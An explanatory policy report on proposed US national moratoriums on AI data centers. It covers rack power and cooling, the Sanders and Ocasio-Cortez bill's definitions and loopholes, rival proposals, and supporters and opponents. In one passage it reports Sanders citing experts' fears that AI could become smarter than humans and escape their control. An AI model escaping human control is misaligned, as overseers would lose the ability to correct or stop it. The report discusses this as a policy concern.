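# Proposals for a National Moratorium on New AI Data Centers in the United States

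## What AI data centers do and how the call for a national halt began

A national moratorium on AI data centers would be a federal ban on building new ones, lasting for a set period or until Congress passes certain safeguards. An AI data center is a building or campus full of servers that companies use to train or run artificial intelligence models. Environmental groups began asking Congress for such a halt in late 2025. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, turned the demand into a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act.

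Some supporters of the halt want to protect the places where data centers are built and the people who pay electric bills there, while others want to slow AI. These goals do not always go together. Whether stopping construction would slow AI depends on what is inside the data centers and how AI companies use them.

### Chips, racks and heat

AI data centers use specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Technicians mount them in racks, which are cabinets a little over two meters tall. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide by the research group Epoch AI, uses an Nvidia rack with 72 GPUs as its standard example. The GPUs are packed close together so that they can exchange data quickly. The rack's processors use more than 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes. A rack in a data center that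 does no AI work commonly uses about 10 kilowatts.

Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, and fans and air conditioning cannot remove it fast enough. A liquid coolant flows through metal plates fixed to the chips and passes the heat to a water circuit, which carries it out of the server rooms. Operators can then cool the water with a cooling tower, which evaporates some of it, or with an air-cooled chiller, which blows outside air over refrigerator coils. Cooling towers work well but use up water for as long as the site runs, while chillers let operators reuse much more of it. Two sites of the same size can therefore take quite different amounts of water from the local supply.

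AI data centers get their power from the public grid, on-site plants, or both, with diesel generators as backup. Grid connections are scarce, and companies in a hurry have turned to their own gas turbines, as Ostrovsky (2026) explains in *What you need to know about AI energy use*.

### Why size is measured in megawatts

Power limits how many chips a site can run and largely determines where companies build, so the industry measures data centers by power capacity in megawatts (millions of watts) rather than by floor space. Analysts' figures usually cover only IT power, the capacity that the computing hardware needs. Cooling and other overheads add another 20 to 50 percent. A site drawing a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) uses as much electricity as around a million US homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Such a site could power somewhat fewer than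 ten thousand of the Nvidia racks.

The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has passed that mark. Epoch AI estimates the IT power of the site, which the company SpaceXAI owns, at 1,246 megawatts. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI bases its estimates on permits, company statements and satellite images of cooling equipment, and believes about 80 percent of its figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The estimates also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on November 6, listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, second to a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon owns and the AI company Anthropic uses.

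Megawatts are only a rough guide to compute, the processing capacity that AI companies want. New Carlisle has more IT power than OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas (1,037 megawatts against 824), but Epoch AI credits Abilene with more compute, equivalent to about 1,019,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips against 818,000 at New Carlisle. The two sites run different chips, and some chips do more calculations per watt than others. A legal limit in megawatts would therefore restrict electricity use more precisely than compute.

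### Training, inference and the appetite for more

Companies use compute mainly for training and inference. Training creates or improves a model by having it learn patterns from vast amounts of data. Inference is running the finished model each time somebody uses it. Ostrovsky estimates that a recent training run for a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, took around 10²⁶ calculations, and that a single chatbot reply takes roughly 10¹⁴. By those figures, one training run uses about as much compute as a trillion replies. ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026, who would reach that total if they asked about a thousand questions each. AI agents, which take on longer tasks such as writing software, use far more compute per request than a chatbot does.

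The final training run is also a fairly small part of developing a model. Much more is spent on experiments, failed attempts and unreleased models. At each of the three developers in Ostrovsky's comparison (OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai), final runs accounted for less than a quarter of spending on research compute.

All of this can happen in the same building. An operator can divide a site among several customers and many jobs, and outsiders often cannot tell who is using the chips or for what. A ban on construction would therefore affect both training and inference, because building plans don't show whether a site will be used to train frontier models, run chatbots, or both.

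Companies keep adding capacity because demand for both training and inference is growing. Epoch AI's guide estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Chips and software have become more efficient, but developers have increased the size of their models by more than enough to offset the savings, and the power needed to train a frontier model has still roughly doubled each year. Larger models have also attracted more customers, who need inference. The power capacity of the largest single site has grown faster still, doubling every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

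Customers are also committing to data center space before it is built. Steele (2026), in *Data center demand exceeds expectations*, a release from the real estate company JLL, reports that only 1 percent of North American capacity was vacant in mid-2026 and that customers had already committed to 95 percent of what was under construction. JLL earns money from this market and has an incentive to describe it as booming, but government figures also show rapid growth. Peck (2026), in *Data center boom stays red-hot*, reports from Census Bureau data that US spending on data center construction reached an annual rate of $105.2 billion in October 2026, up 93.9 percent from a year earlier. The bureau does not separate AI data centers from others.

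An AI data center's computing hardware costs more than its building. In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. The sites it tracked at the time took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt.

### The first calls for a halt

Local governments acted before anyone in Washington did. Ruddock (2025), who advocates moratoriums, reports in the essay *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium* that towns or counties in at least fourteen states had adopted their own by December 2025.

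On October 23, 2025, the environmental organization Food & Water Watch adopted a policy of seeking a full national halt to the approval and construction of "new large-scale data centers", probably the first national organization to do so. Its *Environmental Group Calls for Nationwide Moratorium on All New Data Centers* (2025) cited water, energy, household bills and the hazards of more fossil fuel development. It did not mention jobs or what AI models might do. The group projected that by 2028 data centers supporting AI could use 720 billion gallons of water a year for cooling, and 300 terawatt-hours of electricity, enough for more than 28 million households. Mitch Jones, the group's managing director of policy and litigation, told The Philadelphia Inquirer for *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* that most people had dismissed the idea out of hand.

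Six weeks later, on December 8, more than 230 organizations sent Congress a letter drafted by Food & Water Watch, calling for a national moratorium on new data centers "until adequate regulations can be enacted". Unlike the October position, which had no stated end point, the letter set a condition for ending the moratorium, though a loose one. Jones described the aim as a pause to let regulations catch up (Brady, 2025, *Environmental groups call for a moratorium on data center construction*).

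The full text, Food & Water Watch's *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025), contains a list of five claims about harm, which the groups presented as well established:

- If the number of data centers tripled in five years, they would use as much electricity as about 30 million households.
- The same tripling would require as much water as 18.5 million households use, for cooling alone.
- Fossil fuels supply 56 percent of data centers' electricity.
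- Electricity rates rose 21.3 percent from 2021 to 2024, which the groups blamed largely on data centers.
- AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and raise overall unemployment by up to 20 percent, a forecast they credited to "an AI executive".

The last item is a complaint about the product rather than about where a data center stands or how it cools its servers. It was still a minor complaint at this stage, and Food & Water Watch left it out of its press release, *230+ Groups Call for National Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2025). The release quotes the letter on energy, pollution, water and prices, but stops just before a sentence about "lost jobs, social instability and economic concentration".

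Greenpeace USA, Friends of the Earth and Physicians for Social Responsibility were among the best-known signers. Most of the rest were state and local groups that had fought pipelines, fracking, nuclear plants or plastic. The sign-on form for *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* was open to any nonprofit, congregation, business, union or political club, and the signers included a Florida acupuncture practice. The count of 230 is good evidence that the idea had spread widely among environmental activists, but weaker evidence of how many people supported it.

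### Sanders and the turn toward AI itself

On December 16, 2025, Sanders released a video endorsing a moratorium on data center construction, probably becoming the first member of Congress to do so. His case differed from the letter's. Davidson (2025), in *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*, noted that he cited employment and children's development and did not mention the climate. He did use the same job forecast as the coalition, and attributed it to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He also worried about people who get their emotional support from AI, and asked viewers to imagine a future "where human beings are not interacting with each other", in a passage quoted by Common Dreams. He argued that the moratorium would "give democracy a chance to catch up".

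Sanders still gave the older reasons. In a television interview later that month, which the radio station WCBM (2025) quoted at length, he began with data centers "raising electric bills for people in the communities". But he went on to argue for slowing the whole process down, and offered a halt as a means to that end: "One way to do it would probably be a moratorium on data centers." Congress could fix the problems of water use and electric bills with rules on cooling and on who pays for new power lines, and still let construction go on. Cleaner data centers would not slow AI, however, so a freeze intended to do that is worth having only if it holds back compute.

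In a statement from his Senate office on February 23, 2026, just after Denver's mayor announced a moratorium for the city, Bernie Sanders combined local objections to data centers with warnings about AI itself. He recalled that people had thought his proposal "radical, fringe and Luddite" only a few months before. He agreed with local officials about land, water and electricity costs, but wrote that these were "not the only reasons to support a moratorium". He argued that AI would probably eliminate tens of millions of jobs, and said some experts feared it could soon become smarter than humans and escape their control. The coalition's December letter had not warned of AI surpassing humans or escaping their control.

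Food & Water Watch expanded its case for a moratorium beyond energy and water to include the risk of "national economic catastrophe", the loss of farmland, noise, and threats to children and democracy, as summarized in its March 4, 2026 release, *Comprehensive Report Details Case for Nationwide Moratorium on New Data Centers*.

Three weeks later, on March 25, Bernie Sanders's Senate office presented the bill in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI to ensure the safety of humanity". Congress would still have to address electricity prices and environmental damage before construction could resume, but these were listed third, after the safety of AI products and the sharing of AI's economic gains. Ocasio-Cortez spoke of surveillance, sexual deepfakes and electric bills, and of "the existential harm AI poses to our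 society". The call for a halt had begun five months earlier over water and power, but its main bill was now a proposal to pause AI.

### The letter of June 2026

The coalition's position changed less than that of its allies in Congress. On June 11, 2026, it sent lawmakers a second letter, with more than twice as many signers and much of the same wording. The groups again cited energy demand, fossil fuel pollution, water and electricity prices, and argued that these harms worsen AI's effects on jobs and society. But this time Food & Water Watch included the sentence on lost jobs and economic concentration in its press release.

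That release is unreliable on details. Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026) gives the count as over 500 groups from 47 states in its headline, but more than 520 from 48 in its first paragraph. Food & Water Watch repeated the larger figures two weeks later in its *200+ Groups to Congress* (2026), so it probably stands by those. The signers give no count in the letter's opening and say only that they represent millions of people in all 50 states.

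The release and the letter also differ on scope, which matters more. According to the release, the groups wanted to stop new "hyperscale" data centers, the largest kind, which companies usually build for the biggest cloud and AI firms. That would have been much narrower than the December demand. But in the letter sent by Food & Water Watch (2026), the groups asked for a moratorium "on the approval and construction of new data centers" without mentioning size, as in December. Taken literally, that would cover a modest server building for a bank or a hospital.

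The groups did not endorse a particular bill in the letter either, according to Common Dreams' *Alarmed by 'Rapid, Largely Unregulated Rise' of AI Data Centers* (2026), although Food & Water Watch was a leading backer of the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposal. The same day, they launched the Stop Data Centers Coalition, a permanent campaign to support local, state and national fights. Emily Wurth, Food & Water Watch's organizing director, said a pause would give people time to consider "not how, but if" the industry could operate responsibly, so the pause could become permanent if the answer is no. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version of the bill on June 24. It would halt the expansion of existing data centers as well as the construction of new ones, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

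## What the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would stop, and for how long

Sanders introduced the moratorium in the Senate, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced it in the House three months later, in June 2026. Section 3, which contains the moratorium, is identical in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The sponsors' press releases and handout sometimes describe the moratorium differently, but only the bill's wording would become law.

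### Which data centers count

The bill would count a site as an "artificial intelligence data center" if companies use it "for the development or operation of artificial intelligence models at scale". A site would also count if its rated capacity or peak load exceeds 20 megawatts and its design includes either liquid cooling or racks that can each receive 20 kilowatts or more. Liquid cooling means a system that brings liquid to individual components or submerges the hardware in it.

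The power test relies on things an inspector could measure. Twenty megawatts would run somewhat fewer than 200 of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, and the largest AI sites have at least fifty times that capacity. The 20-kilowatt threshold falls between an ordinary rack, at about 10 kilowatts, and an AI rack, at more than 100. But a hall "designed" for dense racks counts even while it is empty, and a large building with just one such rack might qualify, because the bill refers to power for "a single server rack". The sponsors' handout, *Section by Section*, mentions only facilities that "use" high-performance racks or liquid cooling.

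The use test has no numerical threshold, and the bill defines neither "at scale" nor "artificial intelligence models", so a site far below 20 megawatts could qualify. *Policymakers Consider Temporary Pause on AI Data Center Construction* (2026), a guide for developers from the law firm Troutman, leaves out the use test and presents the bill as a halt for data centers of 20 megawatts or more. The test is also written in the present tense, so a developer could argue that it applies only to operating sites. A court would probably reject that argument, because the section expressly bans the construction of new data centers.

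Developers could not avoid the 20-megawatt threshold by dividing a campus into smaller buildings and giving each to a different subsidiary. Adjacent or "otherwise connected" sites count as one if the same company, or companies under common control, own or operate them. It is unclear whether distant sites linked by fiber-optic cable would count as connected. If they did, a cloud company's network of small data centers could together count as one large AI data center.

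### What work would have to stop

From the day the bill became law, no construction or upgrading of new or existing AI data centers could "commence or proceed". The word "proceed" extends the ban to projects already under way, and the bill doesn't exempt companies that hold permits or have signed contracts. Data centers already in operation could keep running, and their owners could still train models in them. The bill doesn't define "construction" or "upgrading". Four hypothetical sites show when the missing definitions matter.

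Suppose a startup wants to build a 15-megawatt cluster to train its own models. The site is too small to meet the power test, so whether the moratorium covers it depends on the meaning of "at scale". The cluster could hold thousands of GPUs, which is a lot by most standards but very few compared with a gigawatt campus. Coverage would be even less clear if a university planned the same cluster for many kinds of research, only some of it on AI. The bill does not direct any agency to define the term, so the startup might have to build without knowing whether the moratorium applies and wait for a court to decide.

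The bill would treat a bank's planned 30-megawatt facility with liquid cooling as an AI data center, even if the bank used it only for payments and account records, because the building exceeds 20 megawatts and the liquid reaches the processors. With air cooling and ordinary racks, the same building would not meet the power test. The bank could then go ahead, unless its fraud-detection software amounted to running AI models at scale.

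Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge objected to this breadth in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*. She argued that companies also put dense racks in cloud and business data centers, which the definition does not distinguish from frontier AI sites. She added that AI made up only about a quarter of data center workloads in 2025. That figure probably overstates the problem, because it includes work done in older buildings with ordinary racks and air cooling, which the power test would not cover. But she is right about the wording, because the power test does not depend on whether a data center is used for AI.

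Neither sponsor appears to have answered her in public. The best defense of the definition is that inspectors can check it, because power and cooling equipment appear on a building plan. Outsiders often cannot tell what a site's chips are doing, so a ban based only on use would tempt developers to build "cloud" facilities and rent them to AI companies later. The drawback is that some banks and streaming services would have to wait along with OpenAI. Food & Water Watch would probably not object to that, since it wants a halt to "all new data centers".

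The bill would be hardest on a developer with a half-built one-gigawatt campus. Crews would have to stop work on the day of enactment. Epoch AI estimates that such a campus might cost $44 billion, mostly for computing hardware, which the developer might already have ordered. Troutman advises companies to consider how their contracts divide the costs of such a delay, including idle labor, equipment storage and extended insurance. Finished halls that were already running could stay open. Moving equipment into a finished but empty hall might count as construction, because the bill's definition treats equipment and server racks as parts of the data center. The bill also has no exception for making an unfinished structure safe or weatherproof. The local utility could probably keep building a power line to the campus, because it is a separate company and the developer would not own the line.

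The least certain case is an operating data center whose owner wants to replace old chips with new ones. In ordinary English that is an upgrade. On that reading the owner would have to keep the old chips, which would greatly increase the effect of a freeze on compute. But the owner could point out that the heading of section 3 refers only to the construction of new AI data centers. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's House office also described the ban as covering the "expansion" of existing sites, and a chip swap that leaves the building and its power supply unchanged is not obviously an expansion. Courts normally give more weight to a law's operative words than to its heading or a press release, so the stricter reading is more likely to prevail. Even then, replacing a failed chip with an identical one would presumably be a repair. If the manufacturer no longer sold that chip and the only available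 replacement was faster, it would be unclear whether the swap was a repair or an upgrade.

### What Congress would have to pass first

The freeze would last until Congress enacted one or more laws to "ensure" that:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten the well-being of working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
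- Workers benefit from the economic gains of AI and robotics, through policies that prevent AI from displacing them and that share AI companies' wealth with the American people.
- Data centers built or upgraded after the freeze do not raise consumers' utility bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment.
- Affected communities can approve or reject each of these projects.
- No government subsidizes their construction, upgrading or operation.
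- They create union jobs with strong standards, including prevailing wages, registered apprenticeships and project labor agreements, which set the terms of employment for a whole construction project.

The laws would also have to contain a provision that "expressly terminates" the moratorium.

The conditions would be met once the required laws were enacted, so construction could resume before AI companies had shared any wealth. But the laws would have to "ensure" certain results, which is a demanding standard. Congress can require a data center to pay for its own power lines, but guaranteeing that the site will never raise anyone's electric bill is much harder. It is harder still to say what kind of law would prevent AI from displacing workers.

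The safety condition also has a gap. It requires approval only before release, so even after Congress had met every condition on the list, a company could train a powerful model and use it internally without approval. This omission is significant because Bernie Sanders's Senate office presented the bill as a way to slow the development of AI.

Purser called the list a "progressive policy grab bag" and argued that tying so many problems to one solution makes Congress less likely to solve any of them. For example, a lawmaker who wants safety reviews may well oppose mandatory union labor. One reader commented on her essay that the combination could help build a coalition by introducing people who worry about pollution or jobs to the wider risks of AI. That may be a good reason to campaign for the bill, but it does not make the full set of conditions easier to pass.

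### Why the freeze has no end date

A later Congress could ignore the list, because any Congress can amend or repeal ordinary laws passed by an earlier one. It could end the moratorium with one sentence in an unrelated spending bill, without approving any AI products or sharing any of the gains.

A later law might not need to mention termination to end the moratorium. An 1871 law keeps old criminal penalties in force for earlier offenses unless Congress expressly provides otherwise, but in Dorsey v. United States (2012), the Supreme Court held that a later Congress could make its intention clear by implication. *Section by Section* states that future legislation "must include" the listed safeguards, though the sponsors cannot enforce that.

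The list of safeguards could still matter politically, because supporters could judge any later bill against it. If Congress passed every safeguard but left out the termination clause, the moratorium would normally continue, because the sponsors require both.

The sponsors gave the moratorium no end date, so it would continue if Congress did nothing. To end it, opponents would need majorities in both chambers, usually 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. A minority could therefore keep the moratorium in force for years after most of Congress had turned against it. Ocasio-Cortez's office calls the prohibition "temporary", but the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* more precisely calls its length "unspecified".

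The bill has no waivers either. A developer that promised to build a data center with its own clean power, union labor and the neighbors' consent would still have to wait for Congress to lift the freeze for everyone.

### Inspections without a penalty

Under section 3, the Secretary of Energy would send Congress a report on AI data centers every quarter and publish it online. For each site, the report would have to cover energy and water use, greenhouse gas emissions, wastewater, cooling chemicals and noise. It would also have to cover jobs, wages, financing, and agreements over land and utilities. To check compliance, the secretary could issue subpoenas, require written answers, inspect sites and make future permits conditional on obeying the law.

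These reports would help people who live near data centers or study their effects. Researchers' estimates of those effects vary greatly because companies keep much of the data to themselves, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). The reports would reveal much less about AI, because they would not have to include how many chips a site has, how much compute it provides or which models its users train there. The bill's list of required items is a minimum, so a secretary could ask for this information but would not have to.

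Each report would also have to include a certification that the data center has used no federal, state or local subsidies. If tax breaks count as subsidies, many existing sites could not honestly certify this, since Troutman counts 38 states that offer tax incentives to data centers. The bill does not specify what would happen to those sites.

The introduced text also sets no penalty, such as a fine or prison term, for violating the moratorium, and it has no provision that lets neighbors sue. The Justice Department could probably ask a federal court to order a developer to stop building, and a developer who ignored the order would risk punishment for contempt. The threat to withhold permits is weaker than it seems, because state and local governments issue many of the permits a data center needs, and the sponsors did not specify which permits they meant.

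Even so, the ban could work well against large companies. Few lenders would want to finance illegal construction, and Troutman warns that even the possibility of a halt may affect the terms they offer. A developer that had its own money and strongly believed the courts would strike down the law would be harder to deter.

### Other designs for a freeze

Setting an end date would be the simplest change. In *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, calls for a "time-bound" national moratorium on approvals and construction but does not propose a length. It wants to give states, local governments and utility regulators time to write their own rules. It also wants any federal rules in the law to leave them free to adopt stricter ones, which the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill does not guarantee. The institute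 lists that bill as a "strong example" of a time-bound moratorium, even though the bill has no time limit. A more fitting example on the same page is the three-year freeze on tribal lands that Honor the Earth and other Indigenous groups have requested.

Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for a House seat in West Virginia, proposed a two-year national freeze in September 2026. His "Neighbors, Not Servers Act" would stop new construction of data centers that use 20 megawatts or more, whether or not they run AI. The freeze would give the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine time to study how these data centers affect health, water, jobs, bills, property values and the power grid, according to The Vindicator's *Nationwide moratorium pitched for data centers* (2026). Parsi would also ban nondisclosure agreements between developers and public officials and let residents seek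 a local vote on a project. His freeze would not depend on Congress passing a long list of reforms.

Unlike the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, Parsi's plan also includes a penalty, a fine of up to $1 million a day. That would ruin a small developer. But two years of maximum fines would total about $730 million, less than 2 percent of the cost of a one-gigawatt campus. A rich company might pay that to get its data center two years sooner, unless a court also ordered it to stop building.

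Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, also called for an open-ended freeze, but he set a much easier condition for lifting it, which Congress could meet without regulating AI. In November 2026 his office said the halt should last until lawmakers guarantee taxpayers that their rates will not go up, according to a Washington Examiner report reprinted in VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley*.

Senator Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, has proposed different terms for ending a freeze in his own state. According to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), Georgia would lift the freeze only for projects that do not raise water or electric bills, cause pollution, or involve nondisclosure agreements or sweetheart deals. This would work much like a strict licensing system and, unlike the federal bill, would give each developer a reason to avoid these problems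 in its own project.

Another bill would restrict where companies can build. Representative Rashida Tlaib, a Michigan Democrat who also cosponsors the nationwide moratorium, introduced the *No AI Data Centers on Federal Lands Act* (2026) in the House in July. As its title indicates, the bill concerns federal land, so developers could still build on private land.

State freezes usually work through permits. New York's governor paused state environmental permits for data centers of at least 50 megawatts for up to a year, Brookings reports. A New York bill, Senate Bill 9144, would stop state and local permits for data centers of 20 megawatts or more until state agencies issued new rules. Maine's legislature voted to bar permits until November 2027, but the governor vetoed the measure because it did not exempt a project with strong local support.

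Texas instead froze new connections to the power grid, pending an audit by the grid operator and the state utility commission. Governor Greg Abbott issued the order on August 3, 2026 (McGuireWoods, 2026). He had lifted it by late November, after losing his bid for re-election (Hawking, 2026, *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition*).

Whether a moratorium freezes permits, grid connections or construction matters most for projects already under way. A developer that has its permits can usually keep building through a permit freeze, and one with its own gas turbines may not need a new grid connection. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would require both to stop work.

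## Who supports and opposes a national moratorium

A national moratorium has a small group of committed supporters in Congress, several of whom will probably hold powerful committee posts in 2027. Democratic leaders have avoided endorsing it, the data center industry opposes it, and President Donald Trump's administration wants data centers built faster.

### The supporters in Congress

Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House bill with nine cosponsors, all Democrats. The U.S. House of Representatives listed them as Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, Rashida Tlaib of Michigan, Bonnie Watson Coleman of New Jersey, Adelita Grijalva of Arizona, Terri Sewell of Alabama, Jesús García of Illinois, Daniel Goldman of New York, Steve Cohen of Tennessee and André Carson of Indiana. Others may have joined since June. Sanders introduced the Senate bill alone, and Legisletter's bill tracker, *S. 4214* (2026), still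 showed no cosponsors four weeks later. As of late August, U.S. Senate records showed no action on the bill since it was introduced and referred to the Commerce Committee on the same day.

Not all the cosponsors share Sanders's worries about AI itself. Sewell pointed to data centers' "enormous demands for water and other public resources", including in her Alabama district (Office of Rep. Terri Sewell, *Rep. Sewell Cosponsors Legislation to Pause AI Data Center Construction*, 2026).

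Frank Pallone of New Jersey may matter more than the bill's original cosponsors, who did not include him, because he is the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The House referred the bill to that committee, and also to the Foreign Affairs Committee for the parts within that committee's jurisdiction. On June 24, the day Ocasio-Cortez introduced the bill, Pallone surprised colleagues by calling for a national moratorium during a session on more modest energy bills. He urged Congress to take "this political groundswell seriously", as Siegel (2026) reported in *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium*.

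A month later he sounded more cautious. He told Siegel (2026), in *Pallone plots data center crackdown*, that he would first pursue "federal guardrails", meaning pollution rules, siting standards and protections for electricity customers, and turn to a moratorium if that failed. His reasons were largely local. About half a dozen towns in his district had recently adopted moratoriums or rejected major projects. He also cited rising electricity prices, a strained grid and pollution, and said most states had no rules to deal with them.

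Pallone said his approach and New York's, which pauses permits while officials write rules, were "kind of both saying the same thing". But the order makes a large difference if Congress fails to agree on rules. Under Pallone's plan, Congress would try to write rules first, and developers would carry on as before if it failed, so the critics of data centers would have to get a law passed. Under the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, the industry would have to do so, because construction would already be frozen.

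Supporters pushed for the bill again after the midterm elections. On November 17, 2026, McGovern and Chellie Pingree of Maine spoke for it at a press conference hosted by Food & Water Watch outside the Capitol. According to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026), Pingree said data centers were raising costs, "straining our grid" and "dirtying our air and water". McGovern accused the White House of being "asleep at the switch when it comes to AI". Members-elect Adam Hamawy of New Jersey and Will Lawrence of Michigan joined them in calling for a moratorium.

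### Outside groups and the dispute on the left

Environmental groups still lead the campaign outside Congress. Food & Water Watch, which drafted the coalition's letters, now provides a form letter that names the bill and asks lawmakers to support it. The letter cites water, energy bills, the climate and the strain on communities, but none of its reasons concern what AI models might do.

Several general progressive groups also support a moratorium. Progressive Secretary's online letter campaign, *Tell Congress to pass the “Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act”*, lists Demand Progress, People Power United, National Campaign for Justice and the Democracy for America Advocacy Fund as running their own campaigns. After the midterms, the media and internet advocacy group Free Press also called for a federal moratorium, without naming a bill, in Free Press Action's petition *Tell the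 Incoming Congress*. The group campaigns for universal and affordable internet access, so it evidently does not accept the industry's warning that a freeze would restrict the internet.

Writers on the left disagree about whether a moratorium would help them. Two April 2026 articles in the socialist magazine Jacobin both seek democratic control of AI. One of them, *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight*, calls a moratorium "the only leverage we have" to win that control. As evidence, it cites the range of people already fighting data centers, from conservative farmers in Michigan to teenagers and their parents in Georgia. On this view, a freeze is useful because AI companies would then need something from the public and have to bargain for it.

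Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* calls a moratorium "a terrible idea" and a strategic blunder. It accepts that successful freezes would curb AI's growth by denying it energy, but argues that they would probably concentrate wealth further and that the real task is to build democratic oversight of AI development. It also compares local campaigns against data centers to "not in my backyard" politics, in which residents use red tape to keep projects away from their homes.

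The disagreement is about whether stopping construction would make it easier to govern AI afterward. The argument that a freeze creates leverage is stronger for a national freeze than for a local one, because a developer refused by one town can go to the next, leaving the first with nothing to bargain with. But supporters would also have to agree on what they would accept in exchange for lifting the freeze. Food & Water Watch might accept only a permanent halt, while a union might accept good jobs and a utility customer a lower bill, so the industry could try to satisfy one group at a time.

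### The White House, the industry and the unions

The Trump administration has tried to limit data centers' effect on electricity costs but still wants them built quickly. For that reason, Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) gave the bill "long odds" in June.

The industry mainly argues that people depend on data centers for much more than AI. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, warned that a moratorium would "limit internet capacity" and "slow critical services", according to the Washington Examiner. The bill would leave existing data centers running, so it would limit growth in these services rather than cut what people already use. But the bill's 20-megawatt test would also stop some data centers that have little to do with AI, which supports the coalition's argument.

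Companies also worry that one freeze will lead to another. After New York paused permits in July, AI advocates feared the pause could embolden Democrats in other states (Long and Webb, 2026, *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*).

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank in Washington, objects that a freeze does not fit the problems it is meant to solve. In *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Add Up*, Omaar proposes a separate remedy for each. She would address AI safety through model evaluations, transparency requirements and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. She would address electric bills by fixing the design of power markets and the rules that decide who pays for new equipment. She would address jobs by helping communities turn data center investment into lasting local industry. These remedies are better targeted than a freeze, and Congress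 could adopt them all while construction continued. But Congress had not adopted them when Sanders wrote his bill, and his supporters want a freeze partly to force it to act.

Omaar also accuses Sanders of inconsistency for calling technology billionaires untrustworthy while relying on their warnings about AI. This argument is less persuasive, because a chief executive has more to lose by calling the company's own product dangerous than by praising it. Sanders also relies on other sources, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

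Another objection is that a temporary halt could do permanent damage. In the Washington Examiner opinion piece *We've seen the data center hysterics before* (2026), Alex Pfeiffer, a former Trump White House aide, compares the campaign with the movement against nuclear power. He writes that American utilities ordered more than 40 reactors in 1974 but ordered none for three decades after 1978. Suppliers and skilled workers left the industry, and when a utility tried to build again at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the project ran years late and billions of dollars over budget.

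The nuclear comparison is weak evidence about a moratorium, because Congress never imposed one on reactors. By Pfeiffer's own account, the protesters also failed to stop the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, their best-known target. Other causes, such as rising construction costs, probably did much of the damage to the nuclear industry. Still, an industry could plausibly lose skills when it stops building for long enough.

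Pfeiffer has a better example in Stratos, a project planned for 40,000 acres of ranchland in Utah. Its developers intend to generate all of its electricity on site from natural gas, without connecting to the local grid, and claim that it will use less water than the farming it replaces. If they are right, it should not raise the neighbors' electric bills or drain their wells, but the moratorium would still stop it. Food & Water Watch would still have reason to object because the site would burn gas.

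Construction unions have an interest in data center work. Pfeiffer quotes the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) as welcoming a "new generation of IBEW jobs" from data centers, though the remark isn't a statement on the bill. Sanders promises union standards on data centers built after the freeze, but electricians would lose work during the freeze and could not know when it would end.

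Other unions have more to fear from AI than to gain from construction. The heads of the United Auto Workers, the two largest teachers' unions and the AFL-CIO, the country's main union federation, appeared with Sanders to warn about job losses, as Shapero reported in *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*. Their appearance was not an endorsement of a moratorium. The AFL-CIO would find it hard to endorse one because the IBEW is a member.

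### Rules on energy costs instead of a freeze

Many Democrats would let companies build data centers as long as the centers cover their own costs. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer told union leaders in July that his caucus wanted data centers to "pay their fair share" but added, "we have not said, 'Don't build data centers.'" House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries said a moratorium was "certainly not a position that I've articulated at this moment." *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) concluded that Pallone's call for a moratorium had won over few of his colleagues.

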